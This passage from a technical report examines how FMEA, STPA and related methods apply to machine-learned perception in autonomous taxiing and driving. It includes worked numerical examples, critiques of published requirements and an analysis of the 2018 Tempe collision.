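A hypothetical safeguard added to this example uses the same estimate and brakes if the aircraft is more than 4 m from the line. The taxiway is 15 m wide and the outer wheels are 2 m from the aircraft's centre, so a wheel leaves the pavement when the centre is more than 5.5 m from the line. The steering jams and the aircraft heads for the edge at an angle of 5 degrees. (*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists a controller that steers away from the centreline as a cause of a runway excursion.) At a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the aircraft needs 8.3 m to stop and moves another 0.7 m sideways as it does.

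| | On the centreline | Heading for the edge |
|---|---|---|
| True distance from the line | 0 m | 5 m |
| Estimated distance | 1 m | 4 m |
| Response | Slight steering correction | Braking starts 1 m too late |
| Final distance from the line | 1 m | 5.7 m |
| Outer wheel | 4.5 m inside the edge | 0.2 m off the pavement |

With a correct estimate, the aircraft would have stopped with its outer wheel 0.8 m inside the edge. If the network had overestimated the distance by 1 m, the brakes would have come on early and done no harm.

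Near the edge, an error in the estimate is dangerous because of its effect on the safeguard. Working steering would tolerate the error, since an aircraft that is 5 m to the right of the line, with an estimate of 4 m, still steers left. An FMEA row therefore has to name the function that uses the estimate as well as the size and direction of the error.

Suppose the developers count estimates within 0.5 m as accurate and require all errors to stay below 1.2 m. The 1 m error then meets the requirement in both positions. It is harmless on the centreline, but near the edge it belongs to the "expected with error" mode. An FMEA that counts only breaches of the requirement would list neither case. To catch the case near the edge, the developers could make the requirement depend on position. For example, once the aircraft is more than 3 m from the line, the network must not underestimate the distance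 by more than 0.7 m.

Even this does not show how errors add up while the aircraft moves, because each steering correction changes the next image. *SAVER* (2024) presents a verification toolbox and tests it on the Caravan case with noisy images, starting 5 m off the centreline. After 100 m of taxiing, the aircraft could not be relied on to be within 1 m of the line even nine times out of ten. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the network and the controller together to calculate the probability that the aircraft eventually strays too far. An FMEA can show that this calculation is needed, but cannot replace it.

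### The auto-taxi system in EASA's concept paper

EASA describes a broader Boeing system, which handles the whole taxi phase. It receives the clearance from ground control by radio, reads it back, plans a route and drives the aircraft along it. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detects obstacles, and Boeing plans to add cameras to classify them. EASA does not mention TaxiNet or any other learned centreline estimator. Boeing (2025) reported demonstrations at a NASA facility in California, in which a single-engine Cessna taxied while its pilots kept their hands largely off the controls.

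Boeing began its safety analysis with STPA instead of FMEA. The published part divides the system into controllers and lists what each must do. For instance, ground control issues clearances, the "autonomous executive" plans and steers, and the pilots oversee it. EASA's account stops before the steps of identifying unsafe control actions and turning them into requirements. It gives no permitted position error or failure probability.

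The choice of method makes sense for errors that cross several components. If the speech recogniser gets a taxiway name wrong, the planner produces a correct route for the wrong clearance, and the steering follows it accurately. An FMEA could include this as a failure of the speech recogniser, but the protection comes from interactions, because ground control can notice the error in the readback and the crew has to confirm the route before the aircraft moves. If ground control changes the clearance during taxiing, EASA's scenario mentions a new readback but no new confirmation by the crew. The executive's listed duties include asking the pilot to approve a route before executing it, which may cover this case. Boeing should make that explicit, because there is less time to find the mistake when the aircraft is already moving.

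The flight crew acts as the runtime monitor. One pilot is assigned to watch the system, and either pilot can override it or switch it off. EASA's account does not specify how quickly they must react. The following distances assume a reaction time of three seconds, a strong deceleration of 6 m/s², and an aircraft heading for the edge at 5 degrees at the normal speed limits of 30 knots on a straight and 10 knots in a turn.

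| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total movement sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 knots | 46 m | 20 m | 5.8 m |
| 10 knots | 15 m | 2 m | 1.5 m |

On the hypothetical taxiway, with a margin of 5.5 m, the crew would be a good monitor at 10 knots but would react too slowly at 30 knots. The monitoring requirement would therefore need to specify a maximum speed or an automatic check that reacts faster than a pilot.

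### A failure budget for a sequence of images

The reaction time and deceleration come from Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), which analyzes an alert for crews about to taxi past a no-entry sign. Pai notes that current guidance does not explain how to derive a network's performance requirement from a safety objective, and proposes a method for doing so.

Because pilots remain the main safeguard, loss of the alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier fault tree for the system allocated 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs. Pai halves this to allow for two signs on an average flight. The network must detect a sign from at most 85 m away. At 30 knots, reacting and braking take 66 m, leaving 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. In that time the network processes 12 images, and the software confirms the sign if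 the network detects it in enough of them.

Suppose six detections are enough and the network misses the sign in 10 percent of images. If the misses are independent, the network misses the sign in at least seven of the 12 images on about 5 in 100,000 approaches, well within the limit of 2 in 10,000. But if one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, these signs alone cause failures at five times the limit. Developers therefore need to test the network on whole approaches to a sign, not only on single images.

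### From lane departure to lane detector

Persistent errors matter even more for a car that keeps itself centred in its lane. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) starts from the hazard of leaving the lane and works down to the network that detects lane markings. The car in the study is 1.8 m wide and travels at 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 m wide.

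| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Error in lateral position above 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate from earlier lane markings for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detected marking |
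| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared position error below 0.66 |

Shahbeigi and colleagues write that a hazard analysis identified the failure modes, but do not name the method. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, names the three methods it used in its study of a generic lane-centring system: a functional FMEA, STPA and a hazard and operability study, which looks for deviations such as "too much" or "too late". The study produced five safety goals and 73 requirements, all attributed to STPA in the abstract.

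A 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.7 m lane has 0.95 m on each side. An error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m for wind and imperfect steering. The study does not give a frame rate, but 94 frames in 0.94 seconds suggests 100 frames per second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 m.

Specifying both size and duration is a clear improvement on "wrong output". As worded, though, the requirement allows an error of any size for up to 143 frames. If a large error makes the car swerve at 3 m/s², the maximum acceleration in the study, the car reaches the edge of the lane, 0.95 m away, in 0.8 seconds, or 80 frames. The permitted duration should therefore shrink as the error grows. A single good frame also resets the count, so the network could be wrong for 143 frames, right for one and wrong for another 143 without violating the requirement. Pai's rule avoids this problem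 by counting detections within a window, whether or not they are consecutive.

It is harder to rank the direction of an error by danger than the study suggests, because the danger depends on what is on the side the car steers toward. If the car steers for the midpoint between two markings, misplacing the left marking by 1 m moves that midpoint by 0.5 m, to the left if the marking seems too far away and to the right if it seems too close. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a false marking close to the car more dangerous than one farther away, while Smith and colleagues use markings that seem too far away as their example of a hazard.

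### Where traceability breaks down

The most questionable step is the one from permitted duration to accuracy. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to follow one another, with a growth factor of 1.05. They do not print the equation, but the following one, in which each error makes the next 5 percent more likely, reproduces their result:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here P is the probability of an error in the first frame. The solution is P < 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of at least 0.973. But the paper adopts a requirement of 0.889, which raises the permitted error rate from 2.7 to 11.1 percent. It says the calculated value was balanced against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" but describes neither, so readers cannot trace the new figure back to the hazard.

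The calculated value is also unreliable. After about 75 consecutive errors, the factors in the equation exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Capping them at 1 raises the limit on P to about 24 percent, and an accuracy of 0.889 would be good enough. If each error instead makes the next one 20 percent more likely, the limit drops to about 7 percent and 0.889 would not be enough. The result depends almost entirely on how strongly errors cluster, and Shahbeigi and colleagues present no measurement of that.

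For frames without a detection, they appear to assume no clustering at all. Their limit is 79.8 percent of frames, and

0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

is the probability of 94 such frames in a row if each is independent of the last. By this calculation, a detector that finds no marking in almost four frames out of five would be acceptable. On a real road, a single 30 m stretch of worn paint lasts 97 frames at this speed and could break the requirement by itself.

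It is also unclear whether 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to an hour of driving or to one run of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs, so the difference is large.

The other network requirements have similar gaps. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the recall requirement from the stricter error limit of 2.7 percent. But when nearly every frame contains markings, as on most motorways, a network with a recall of 0.910 misses them in about 9 percent of frames.

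At the perception level, position error is limited to 0.66 m, but for the network the same number limits the mean squared error, which is measured in square metres. A network that places both lane markings 0.8 m too far to the left has a mean squared error of 0.64 m² and passes, although the lane centre is wrong by 0.8 m. Keeping the 0.66 m limit would require a mean squared error below 0.66², or about 0.44 m², and even then a few individual errors could be much larger.

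### Conditions and justifications

All these network requirements apply to one example set of conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational domain into partial operational domains (PODs), such as a motorway in sunshine or the same motorway in rain. They attach performance requirements to each POD and add PODs until they cover every condition that affects the network. If road surface affects the network and air temperature does not, the team records that it left temperature out.

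This gives "robustness" a testable meaning, since the network has to meet its requirements in each POD. However, merging the conditions from separate tests can hide untested combinations. If a team tests fresh markings in sunshine and worn markings in rain, a merged list would contain both kinds of weather and both kinds of marking, although nobody has tested worn markings in sunshine. COAST has the same problem when it checks airlines and aircraft types separately. The York team leaves the exact specification of PODs to later work.

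*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey of methods for deriving such requirements, also found few concrete ways to trace them from the system to the network. One published approach links several kinds of model in a matrix but does not explain why the linked elements belong together. The survey also found no agreed definition of robustness. Labels in the training data may be inconsistent too. In one experiment, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, matched their earlier labels only 81 percent of the time.

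For traceability, the survey recommends satisfaction arguments, which explain in writing why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the higher-level one. The York case study includes a table linking each requirement to a justification in the text. These links are only as useful as the justifications themselves, and the justification for the 0.889 figure is only one sentence long.

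### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives an account that a satisfaction argument needs, of how a problem in development becomes a hazard on the road. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, leads to an insufficiency, or weakness, in the trained model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, turn the insufficiency into an error in the output. If later processing does not compensate for the error, the system fails and may behave unsafely. The lane examples in the table are illustrative, while the kinds of measure come from Burton.

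| Link | Example for a lane detector | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause to insufficiency | The training data contain few worn markings, so the network recognises only fresh paint reliably | Collect more images of worn markings |
| Insufficiency to error | On a worn stretch in low sun, the network misses the left marking | Restrict the function to roads or weather where this is unlikely |
| Error to failure | The car calculates the wrong lane centre and leaves its lane | Compare the result with a second source, or reject implausibly fast changes |

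An FMEA can cover all three links. In Burton's version, the analyst treats the insufficiency as the failure mode, identifies its causes and the safety goal violation it could lead to, and then assesses the measures against each. This failure mode is one level lower than in an FMEA of the output, where "marking missed" is the failure mode and the network's weakness with worn paint is a cause.

The middle link is the least developed. Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector has columns for the type of error, the insufficiency, its cause, the measures and how to assess them, but none for the triggering condition or the effect. Without the triggering condition, a team has no basis for an occurrence score. The table would also need columns for the size and duration of the error. An FMEA can include only insufficiencies that somebody has thought of. To find the others, Burton recommends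 working backwards from failures found in tests.

Burton also asks for the diagnostic coverage of each runtime measure, which is the share of a given type of error that it detects. The York study lacks this figure. Suppose a detector makes 600 dangerous misses and 400 dangerous false detections in a million frames. If a comparison with a map catches 60 percent of the misses and a plausibility check catches 90 percent of the false detections, 240 misses and 40 false detections remain undetected, a total of 280 errors.

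The same calculation could repair the break in the York requirements. If the lane detector may be wrong in 11.1 percent of frames but the car can tolerate only 2.7 percent, the "architectural mitigations" have to catch at least

1 − 2.7 / 11.1 ≈ 76 percent

of the errors. That would be a requirement somebody could test, provided the test used long runs of errors as well as isolated ones.

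## Misclassified road users: FMEA for a perception classifier

A lane detector's position errors have a size and a direction, but a classifier picks a label from a list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. "Wrong label" is as broad a failure mode as "wrong output" was for the road-grip estimator. In 2019 Rick Salay and colleagues proposed classification FMEA (CFMEA), which treats each combination of a true class and a different perceived class as a separate failure mode. The 2021 survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes CFMEA as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in the perception models of automated vehicles.

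### Severity depends on the car's response

Labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist does no harm in itself. The harm depends on how the car drives near cyclists. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), Salay's group therefore measured "incurred severity", which compares the car's action with the action of a reference system that perceives correctly. For a true class i and a perceived class j,

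incurred severity = S(action for j, i) − S(action for i, i)

where S(a, i) is the severity of the worst outcome that action a can have when the road user is really an i. Earlier approaches only sorted perception failures into safety-critical and harmless ones, while this measure can take any value.

The group's case study examined uncertainty in classifying road users. If the car drives less cautiously around cyclists than around pedestrians, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist probably has a positive incurred severity. If it treats both alike, the value is zero and the error is harmless however often it occurs. The value can also be negative when the mistake makes the car more careful than necessary. Subtracting the severity expected under perfect classification removes harm that would have happened anyway, such as hitting someone who steps out one metre ahead of the car.

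### A worked example with three classes

The numbers in this example are invented. A car in town slows to 30 km/h near a pedestrian and 40 km/h near a cyclist, and stays at 50 km/h near another vehicle. In the worst case, a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead, a cyclist swerves out 14 m ahead, or a vehicle pulls out 20 m ahead. The car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 8.5 m to stop from 30 km/h, 13.3 m from 40 km/h and 19 m from 50 km/h. It therefore stops in time in all three cases if it classifies the road user correctly.

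If the classifier labels the pedestrian a cyclist, the car arrives at 40 km/h, or 11.11 metres per second. It travels 5.56 m before the brakes act, which leaves 6.44 m, and it hits the pedestrian at

√(11.11² − 2 × 8 × 6.44) ≈ 4.5 metres per second, or 16 km/h.

The same calculation gives the other impact speeds.

| True class | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled cyclist | Labelled vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
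| Pedestrian | 0 | 16 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0 | 32 km/h |
| Vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correct classification always gives an impact speed of zero in this example, so the impact speed can serve as the incurred severity. The team then needs to know how often each error occurs. Suppose the car meets 3,000 pedestrians, 1,000 cyclists and 6,000 vehicles. The last column shows the risk if the developers change one driving rule so that the car also slows to 30 km/h for cyclists.

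| Failure mode | Cases | Impact speed | Cases × speed | After the rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian labelled cyclist | 90 | 16 | 1,440 | 0 |
| Pedestrian labelled vehicle | 6 | 38 | 228 | 228 |
| Cyclist labelled pedestrian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist labelled vehicle | 10 | 32 | 320 | 320 |
| Vehicle labelled cyclist | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle labelled pedestrian | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
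| Total | 192 | | 1,988 | 548 |

The new rule cuts the risk by 72 percent, although the classifier makes the same 192 errors as before. Retraining that halved the most common error would cut the risk by only 36 percent. The drawback of the rule is that the car drives at 30 instead of 40 km/h whenever it perceives a cyclist, which happens 1,060 times (940 real cyclists, 90 pedestrians and 30 vehicles).

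The size of the benefit depends on the severity scale. Harm rises faster than speed, and if the team squares the impact speeds, as in kinetic energy, the reduction is 55 percent. The zeros in the bottom row are also too low, because a car that mistakes a parked van for a pedestrian brakes without an obvious reason, and the driver behind may not expect it.

The developers could also make the car slow down only when the classifier is unsure. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception* describes a follow-up proposal by Salay's group that combines the perception system's confidence with formal rules for safe driving. The car considers every plausible reading of the scene and picks an action that is safe for all of them. If the true reading is among them 99 percent of the time, the action is safe at least that often. In the example, suppose the classifier marks 150 of the 1,060 perceived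 cyclists as possible pedestrians, including 80 of the 90 mislabelled pedestrians. The risk falls to 708, and the car slows down 150 times instead of 1,060. This works only if the confidence values are reliable, which a team has to test separately.

### Long lists of classes

Three classes give six failure modes, but the number grows almost with the square of the number of classes. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses a similar method for traffic signs, where each failure mode is a sign of class A being classified as class B. The German benchmark it uses has 43 classes, which give 1,806 failure modes. The researchers gave each one a severity from 0 to 2 and estimated its probability from a confusion matrix, which counts how often a model assigned each class to the test images of every other class.

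This supports the occurrence column better than a team's opinion would, but many of the 1,806 cells will contain a zero. If a sign has 60 test images and no model ever confused it with a particular other sign, the true rate of that confusion could still be about 5 percent, by the 3/n rule used for rare aircraft types. The severity matrix also depends only on the two classes, not on the car's response, so a change of driving rule like the one above would not alter it unless someone rescored the pairs.

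*Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) finds that distance in a class hierarchy captures the severity of a misclassification only to a limited degree. Such a hierarchy places pedestrians and cyclists close together as vulnerable road users, and both far from lorries. But in the three-class example, the two closest classes account for most of the risk.

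*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) is less detailed. It rates threats to driving perception by impact and feasibility. Detection failure after a shift in the data has high impact and medium feasibility, so its risk is high and requires uncertainty estimation and retraining. Late output has a low risk, which is accepted with monitoring. "Feasibility" suits an attack better than a change in the weather. Like a single row for wrong output, a single row for missed detections can show a developer that a monitor is necessary, but not which errors it has to catch.

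### Missed objects, wrong positions and sequences

A table of class pairs covers only objects that the system has detected. Suppose the car in the example fails to detect 30 of the 3,000 pedestrians and hits them at 50 km/h without braking. These misses add 30 × 50 = 1,500 to the risk, more than any single class error. The total is then 3,488 under the old driving rule and 2,048 under the new one, so the new rule reduces it by 41 percent instead of 72. Adding a "not detected" column would cover these misses, and adding a "nothing there" row would cover phantom objects.

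Position errors are harder to add to a confusion matrix because they are not categories. If the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly but places them 5 m too far away, the matrix counts a success. The perceived class can also change from frame to frame, as it did before an automated test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The matrix counts each frame separately, so it does not show these changes.

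*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) replaces the class pair with a hazardous misperception pattern, which combines a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would make the car behave dangerously in it. In the paper's example, a car waiting to turn left may turn too early because it fails to detect an oncoming vehicle or misjudges that vehicle's position or speed. A pattern might be "misses a vehicle within 20 m in at least 30 percent of the frames", and the same misses at a greater distance might be harmless.

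They then split the crash rate for each pattern into factors, roughly

crash rate = scenario rate × probability of the pattern × probability of a crash given both

If a car makes four such turns an hour, the pattern occurs in one turn in 100,000, and half of those cases end in a crash, the crash rate is 4 × 0.00001 × 0.5, or two crashes in 100,000 hours. Engineers can estimate the number of turns and the share of cases that end in a crash from driving and simulation, and the frequency of the pattern becomes a requirement that developers can test. The York study of lane keeping had no such link between the car and its network. The argument is weakest in its additional claim that the listed patterns cover every hazardous misperception, which testing on known patterns cannot establish.

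One way to find error patterns is to work backwards from a hazardous vehicle behaviour to the sequences of errors in each module that would produce it, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) do in *STEAM & MoSAFE*. The errors in these sequences vary in magnitude and over time, so the approach suits errors in position better than errors in class.

The distinction between hazardous and benign errors also matters for runtime monitors. In the three-class example, a monitor that reacted to all 192 errors would interrupt the drive 86 times for mistakes with no incurred severity. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) judges monitors by whether they stop hazardous misperceptions and ignore benign ones, and by how much their false alarms reduce availability. Some of the monitors it compares raised so many false alarms that drivers would often have had to take over. The researchers'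 own monitor, which uses human-readable fuzzy rules, protected the car without such frequent takeovers. This result is promising but comes from a single use case.

### Failure modes for categories and numbers

Unlike CFMEA, the method in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the seven kinds of function failure in the AIAG and VDA handbook: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed function. A pump's flow can decline over time or exceed a limit, but a category such as "cyclist" can do neither. The paper therefore drops degraded and exceeding function for categories, and classes an incorrect category delivered on time as partial function.

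They also added an eighth kind, early function, for a correct value that arrives too soon. Under the old list, one team might have classified this as an unintended function and another as an intermittent one. With a separate category, engineers can classify the problem consistently and are more likely to remember to look for it.

Their example is a cruise control that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers have complained that such systems miss signs or brake hard for a limit that is too low. The recognition function outputs the limit, a category, and the distance to where it begins, a number. These two outputs need different failure modes. For instance, the distance can be too long while the limit is correct.

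Both complaints show why the taxonomy needs CFMEA's class pairs as a further level. Reading an 80 sign as 30 and reading a 30 sign as 80 are both "partial function", but the first makes the car brake unnecessarily and the second makes it drive at 80 in a 30 zone. Campean and colleagues advise against considering effects while naming failure modes, because that may bias the later judgment of the effects. A team can follow this advice by listing all the class pairs before scoring any.

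Errors in the two outputs can also combine. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h misreads an 80 km/h sign 100 m ahead as 30 km/h. To slow to 30 km/h by the sign, it has to brake at 2.1 m/s², which is uncomfortable. If it also places the sign only 40 m ahead, it has to brake at 5.3 m/s², and the car behind may hit it. Campean and colleagues treat the two outputs as independent, because the distance can be right when the limit is wrong, but add that an analysis should account for any correlation. A correlation seems likely, because raindrops on the camera can make a sign hard to both read and locate.

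### Camera failures as causes

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) examined causes of this kind in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. They identified 26 failures through a component-by-component FMEA of a front-facing camera and from the literature.

| Component | Failures |
|---|---|
| Lens | Wrong brightness, blur, broken lens, failed vibration reduction, dirt, flare, rain |
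| Lens and camera body | Condensation, heat, ice, sand, water, salt water, wind |
| Camera body | Electrical overload |
| Colour filter | Wrong colours |
| Image sensor | Banding, bright lines, dead pixels, spots |
| Image processor | No output; uncorrected colour fringes, lens distortion, noise or softness; raw colour data left unconverted |

Each failure causes the camera to produce either no image or an altered one. A simple timer can detect a missing image, and software can easily recognise a completely black or white one. Most altered images are harder to detect, and some that software can detect, such as those from a broken lens, are difficult to restore. Ceccarelli and Secci found a known countermeasure for almost every failure, from heated lenses to software that removes dirt from the image, but no approach that covers them all. They gave no risk ratings because they had no data on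 how often these failures occur.

Instead they measured the effects. They set aside failures that produce no image, are very rare or have no definite appearance, and merged those that look alike. That left 15 kinds of failure in 130 variants. They used software to apply each variant to street photographs from the KITTI dataset, for example by overlaying pictures of raindrops, and then ran six object detectors on the altered images to find cars. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of cars found with the share of detections that are correct. On clean images the detectors scored between 86 and 90 percent.

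| Failure | Effect on car detection |
|---|---|
| Dead pixels | At worst from 88 to 84 percent |
| Dirt | At worst from 86 to 74 percent |
| Rain | At worst from 88 to 21 percent |
| Moderate blur | No detector above 60 percent, although a person can still see the cars |
| Loss of colour | All four single-camera detectors below 10 percent |
| Colour fringes with blur | At worst from 87 to below 1 percent |

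Two of the detectors use a pair of cameras and also estimate each car's position in space. With mild colour fringes, one of them still scored 80 percent for detecting cars in the 2D image, but its score for 3D boxes fell from 58 to about 2 percent. It still recognised most cars as cars but got their position or dimensions wrong, so a CFMEA would have found almost nothing wrong with this detector.

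Ceccarelli and Secci then tested 17 of the variants in a driving simulator on a trained agent that steers by a single camera. The agent predicts five points of its path from each image, and an ordinary controller follows them. Each variant affected every image in a run. They did 150 runs for each variant and 150 with clean images, on straight roads, single turns and longer routes in three kinds of weather, for a total of 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of driving.

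There were 4 collisions in 150 runs with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. Differences this small could be chance. The worst failures were a black image, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. Most collisions happened in turns. On straight roads, the agent could usually still avoid the vehicle in front. A few runs succeeded even with a black image, because the car drove straight ahead and met nothing. Some runs timed out, generally because the agent could not decide how to continue. In a few cases, the car stopped to avoid another vehicle and never started again.

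The object detectors tolerated most lens scratches well, yet the scratched lens in the simulator was among the worst failures for the driving agent. The networks, images and tasks all differed, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered, but it does show that a team cannot copy a severity score from one learned function to another that uses the same camera. Ceccarelli and Secci also conclude that the criticality of a failure depends on the application.

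### Probabilities for causes

A camera FMEA lists causes but not how they combine. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) proposes modelling this with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Unlike a fault tree, the network allows one cause to affect several others and to make an effect more likely without always producing it.

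In Gansch and colleagues' first example, weather affects an object's brightness, and both affect whether a camera system misses the object. The system misses 5.5 percent of objects overall. In the table below, the middle column gives the miss rate among objects that happen to have a given brightness. The last column gives the miss rate if every object were set to that brightness and the weather stayed as it is. Both columns follow from the probabilities in their paper.

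| Brightness | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Bright objects have the lowest miss rate because most of them appear in sunshine, and sunshine helps for other reasons. Brightness itself is best at a medium level. For high brightness, the observed rate is

(0.33 × 0.04 + 0.06 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.105) / 0.40 ≈ 4.8 percent

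where 0.33, 0.06 and 0.01 are the shares of all objects that are bright in sun, rain and snow. For the rate after an intervention, the weights are the shares of the weather itself:

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.105 ≈ 5.9 percent

An engineer who relied on the observed rates would brighten the images before detection. In the model, brightening raises the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 percent, while shifting images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 percent. The differences are small and the data are illustrative, but an FMEA team can easily make the same mistake by listing a correlation in test results as a cause and choosing an action based on it.

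The second example has two different sensors, and the system rarely misses an object unless both sensors miss it. The first sensor has difficulty with small or hidden objects, and the second with dense traffic and distant objects. Dense traffic also hides more objects, so it affects both sensors at once, but a fault tree would treat these four conditions as independent. A miss is 9.6 times as likely in dense traffic as in light traffic. When traffic is dense and the object is largely hidden, a miss is 32 times as likely as in light traffic with nothing in the way.

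The model can also separate the two ways traffic causes misses. Almost all of the effect comes through the second sensor, so improving that sensor in dense traffic would help far more than improving how the first one handles the extra hidden objects. Eliminating occlusion would leave 51 percent of current misses, because the traffic would still be dense. The correlation in the observed rates exaggerates the benefit by suggesting that only 40 percent would remain.

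The analysis depends on the arrows being right. Gansch and colleagues want experts to draw them and the probabilities to be estimated from data, since people judge probabilities poorly. But leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. If fog impairs both sensors and the model omits fog, it will underestimate how often the sensors fail together, just as a fault tree would. The numbers do not come from a real perception system, and Gansch and colleagues leave validation on real data to future work.

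The amount of data required could be a serious obstacle. The first sensor needs a miss rate for each of nine combinations of object size and occlusion. In the example, the rate for large, fully visible objects is 0.25 percent. Estimating it to within about 10 percent of its true value takes around 100 misses, or 40,000 correctly labeled objects of this kind. Distinguishing four kinds of weather would increase the number of combinations to 36.

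A team could extend the last node from "detected" and "missed" to a list of perceived classes to get an occurrence score for every CFMEA failure mode under every condition. But in the three-class example, only 90 of the 3,000 pedestrians were labelled as cyclists, an average of ten for each of the nine combinations. Only six were labelled as vehicles, the error with the highest impact speed, so at least three of the nine combinations would have no examples of it.

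## The 2018 Tempe collision: a test of what FMEA would find

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 running software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, was travelling at 72 km/h with one employee at the wheel to supervise. Before the collision, the software changed its classification of the woman several times in a few seconds.

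The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), has enough detail to fill in an FMEA after the event. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whose investigating group included one member each from Uber and Volvo. Nothing appears to have broken, which makes the crash a hard test for a method built around failures.

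### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stays in place | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place | None |
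| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, but no emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | | | Impact at 63 km/h |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal based on its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

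Those positions would have been enough to predict the collision. When the radar first detected the pedestrian, she was about 3 m from the median. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, which by the NTSB's road measurements means that she had walked about 3 m in 1.7 seconds. At that pace she would cover another 7 m in the remaining time and be in the right lane, in front of the car. The car was still 74 m away, and to stop in that distance it needed a deceleration of only

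20² / (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 m/s²

which is ordinary firm braking.

The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, but it never classified the victim as one. The NTSB attributes the wrong labels to the lack of a crosswalk as well. That explains the missing goal better than it explains the labels, since the software could recognise pedestrians elsewhere on the road. Her bicycle may have caused the misclassification.

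### One second without emergency braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back emergency braking for one second to check whether the hazard was real and to let the operator take over. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no hazard. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

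If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

When the software recognised the emergency in Tempe, the car was travelling at 70 km/h, about 22 m from the pedestrian. Stopping in time would have required a deceleration of 8.5 m/s², more than the limit of 7 m/s². Removing the suppression alone would have let the car brake immediately, within its limits on deceleration and on how quickly deceleration could increase. This would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to roughly 50 km/h, because the car had begun to slow slightly and would have needed more than a second to reach 7 m/s². With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have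 been about 35 km/h.

### The operator as the last fallback

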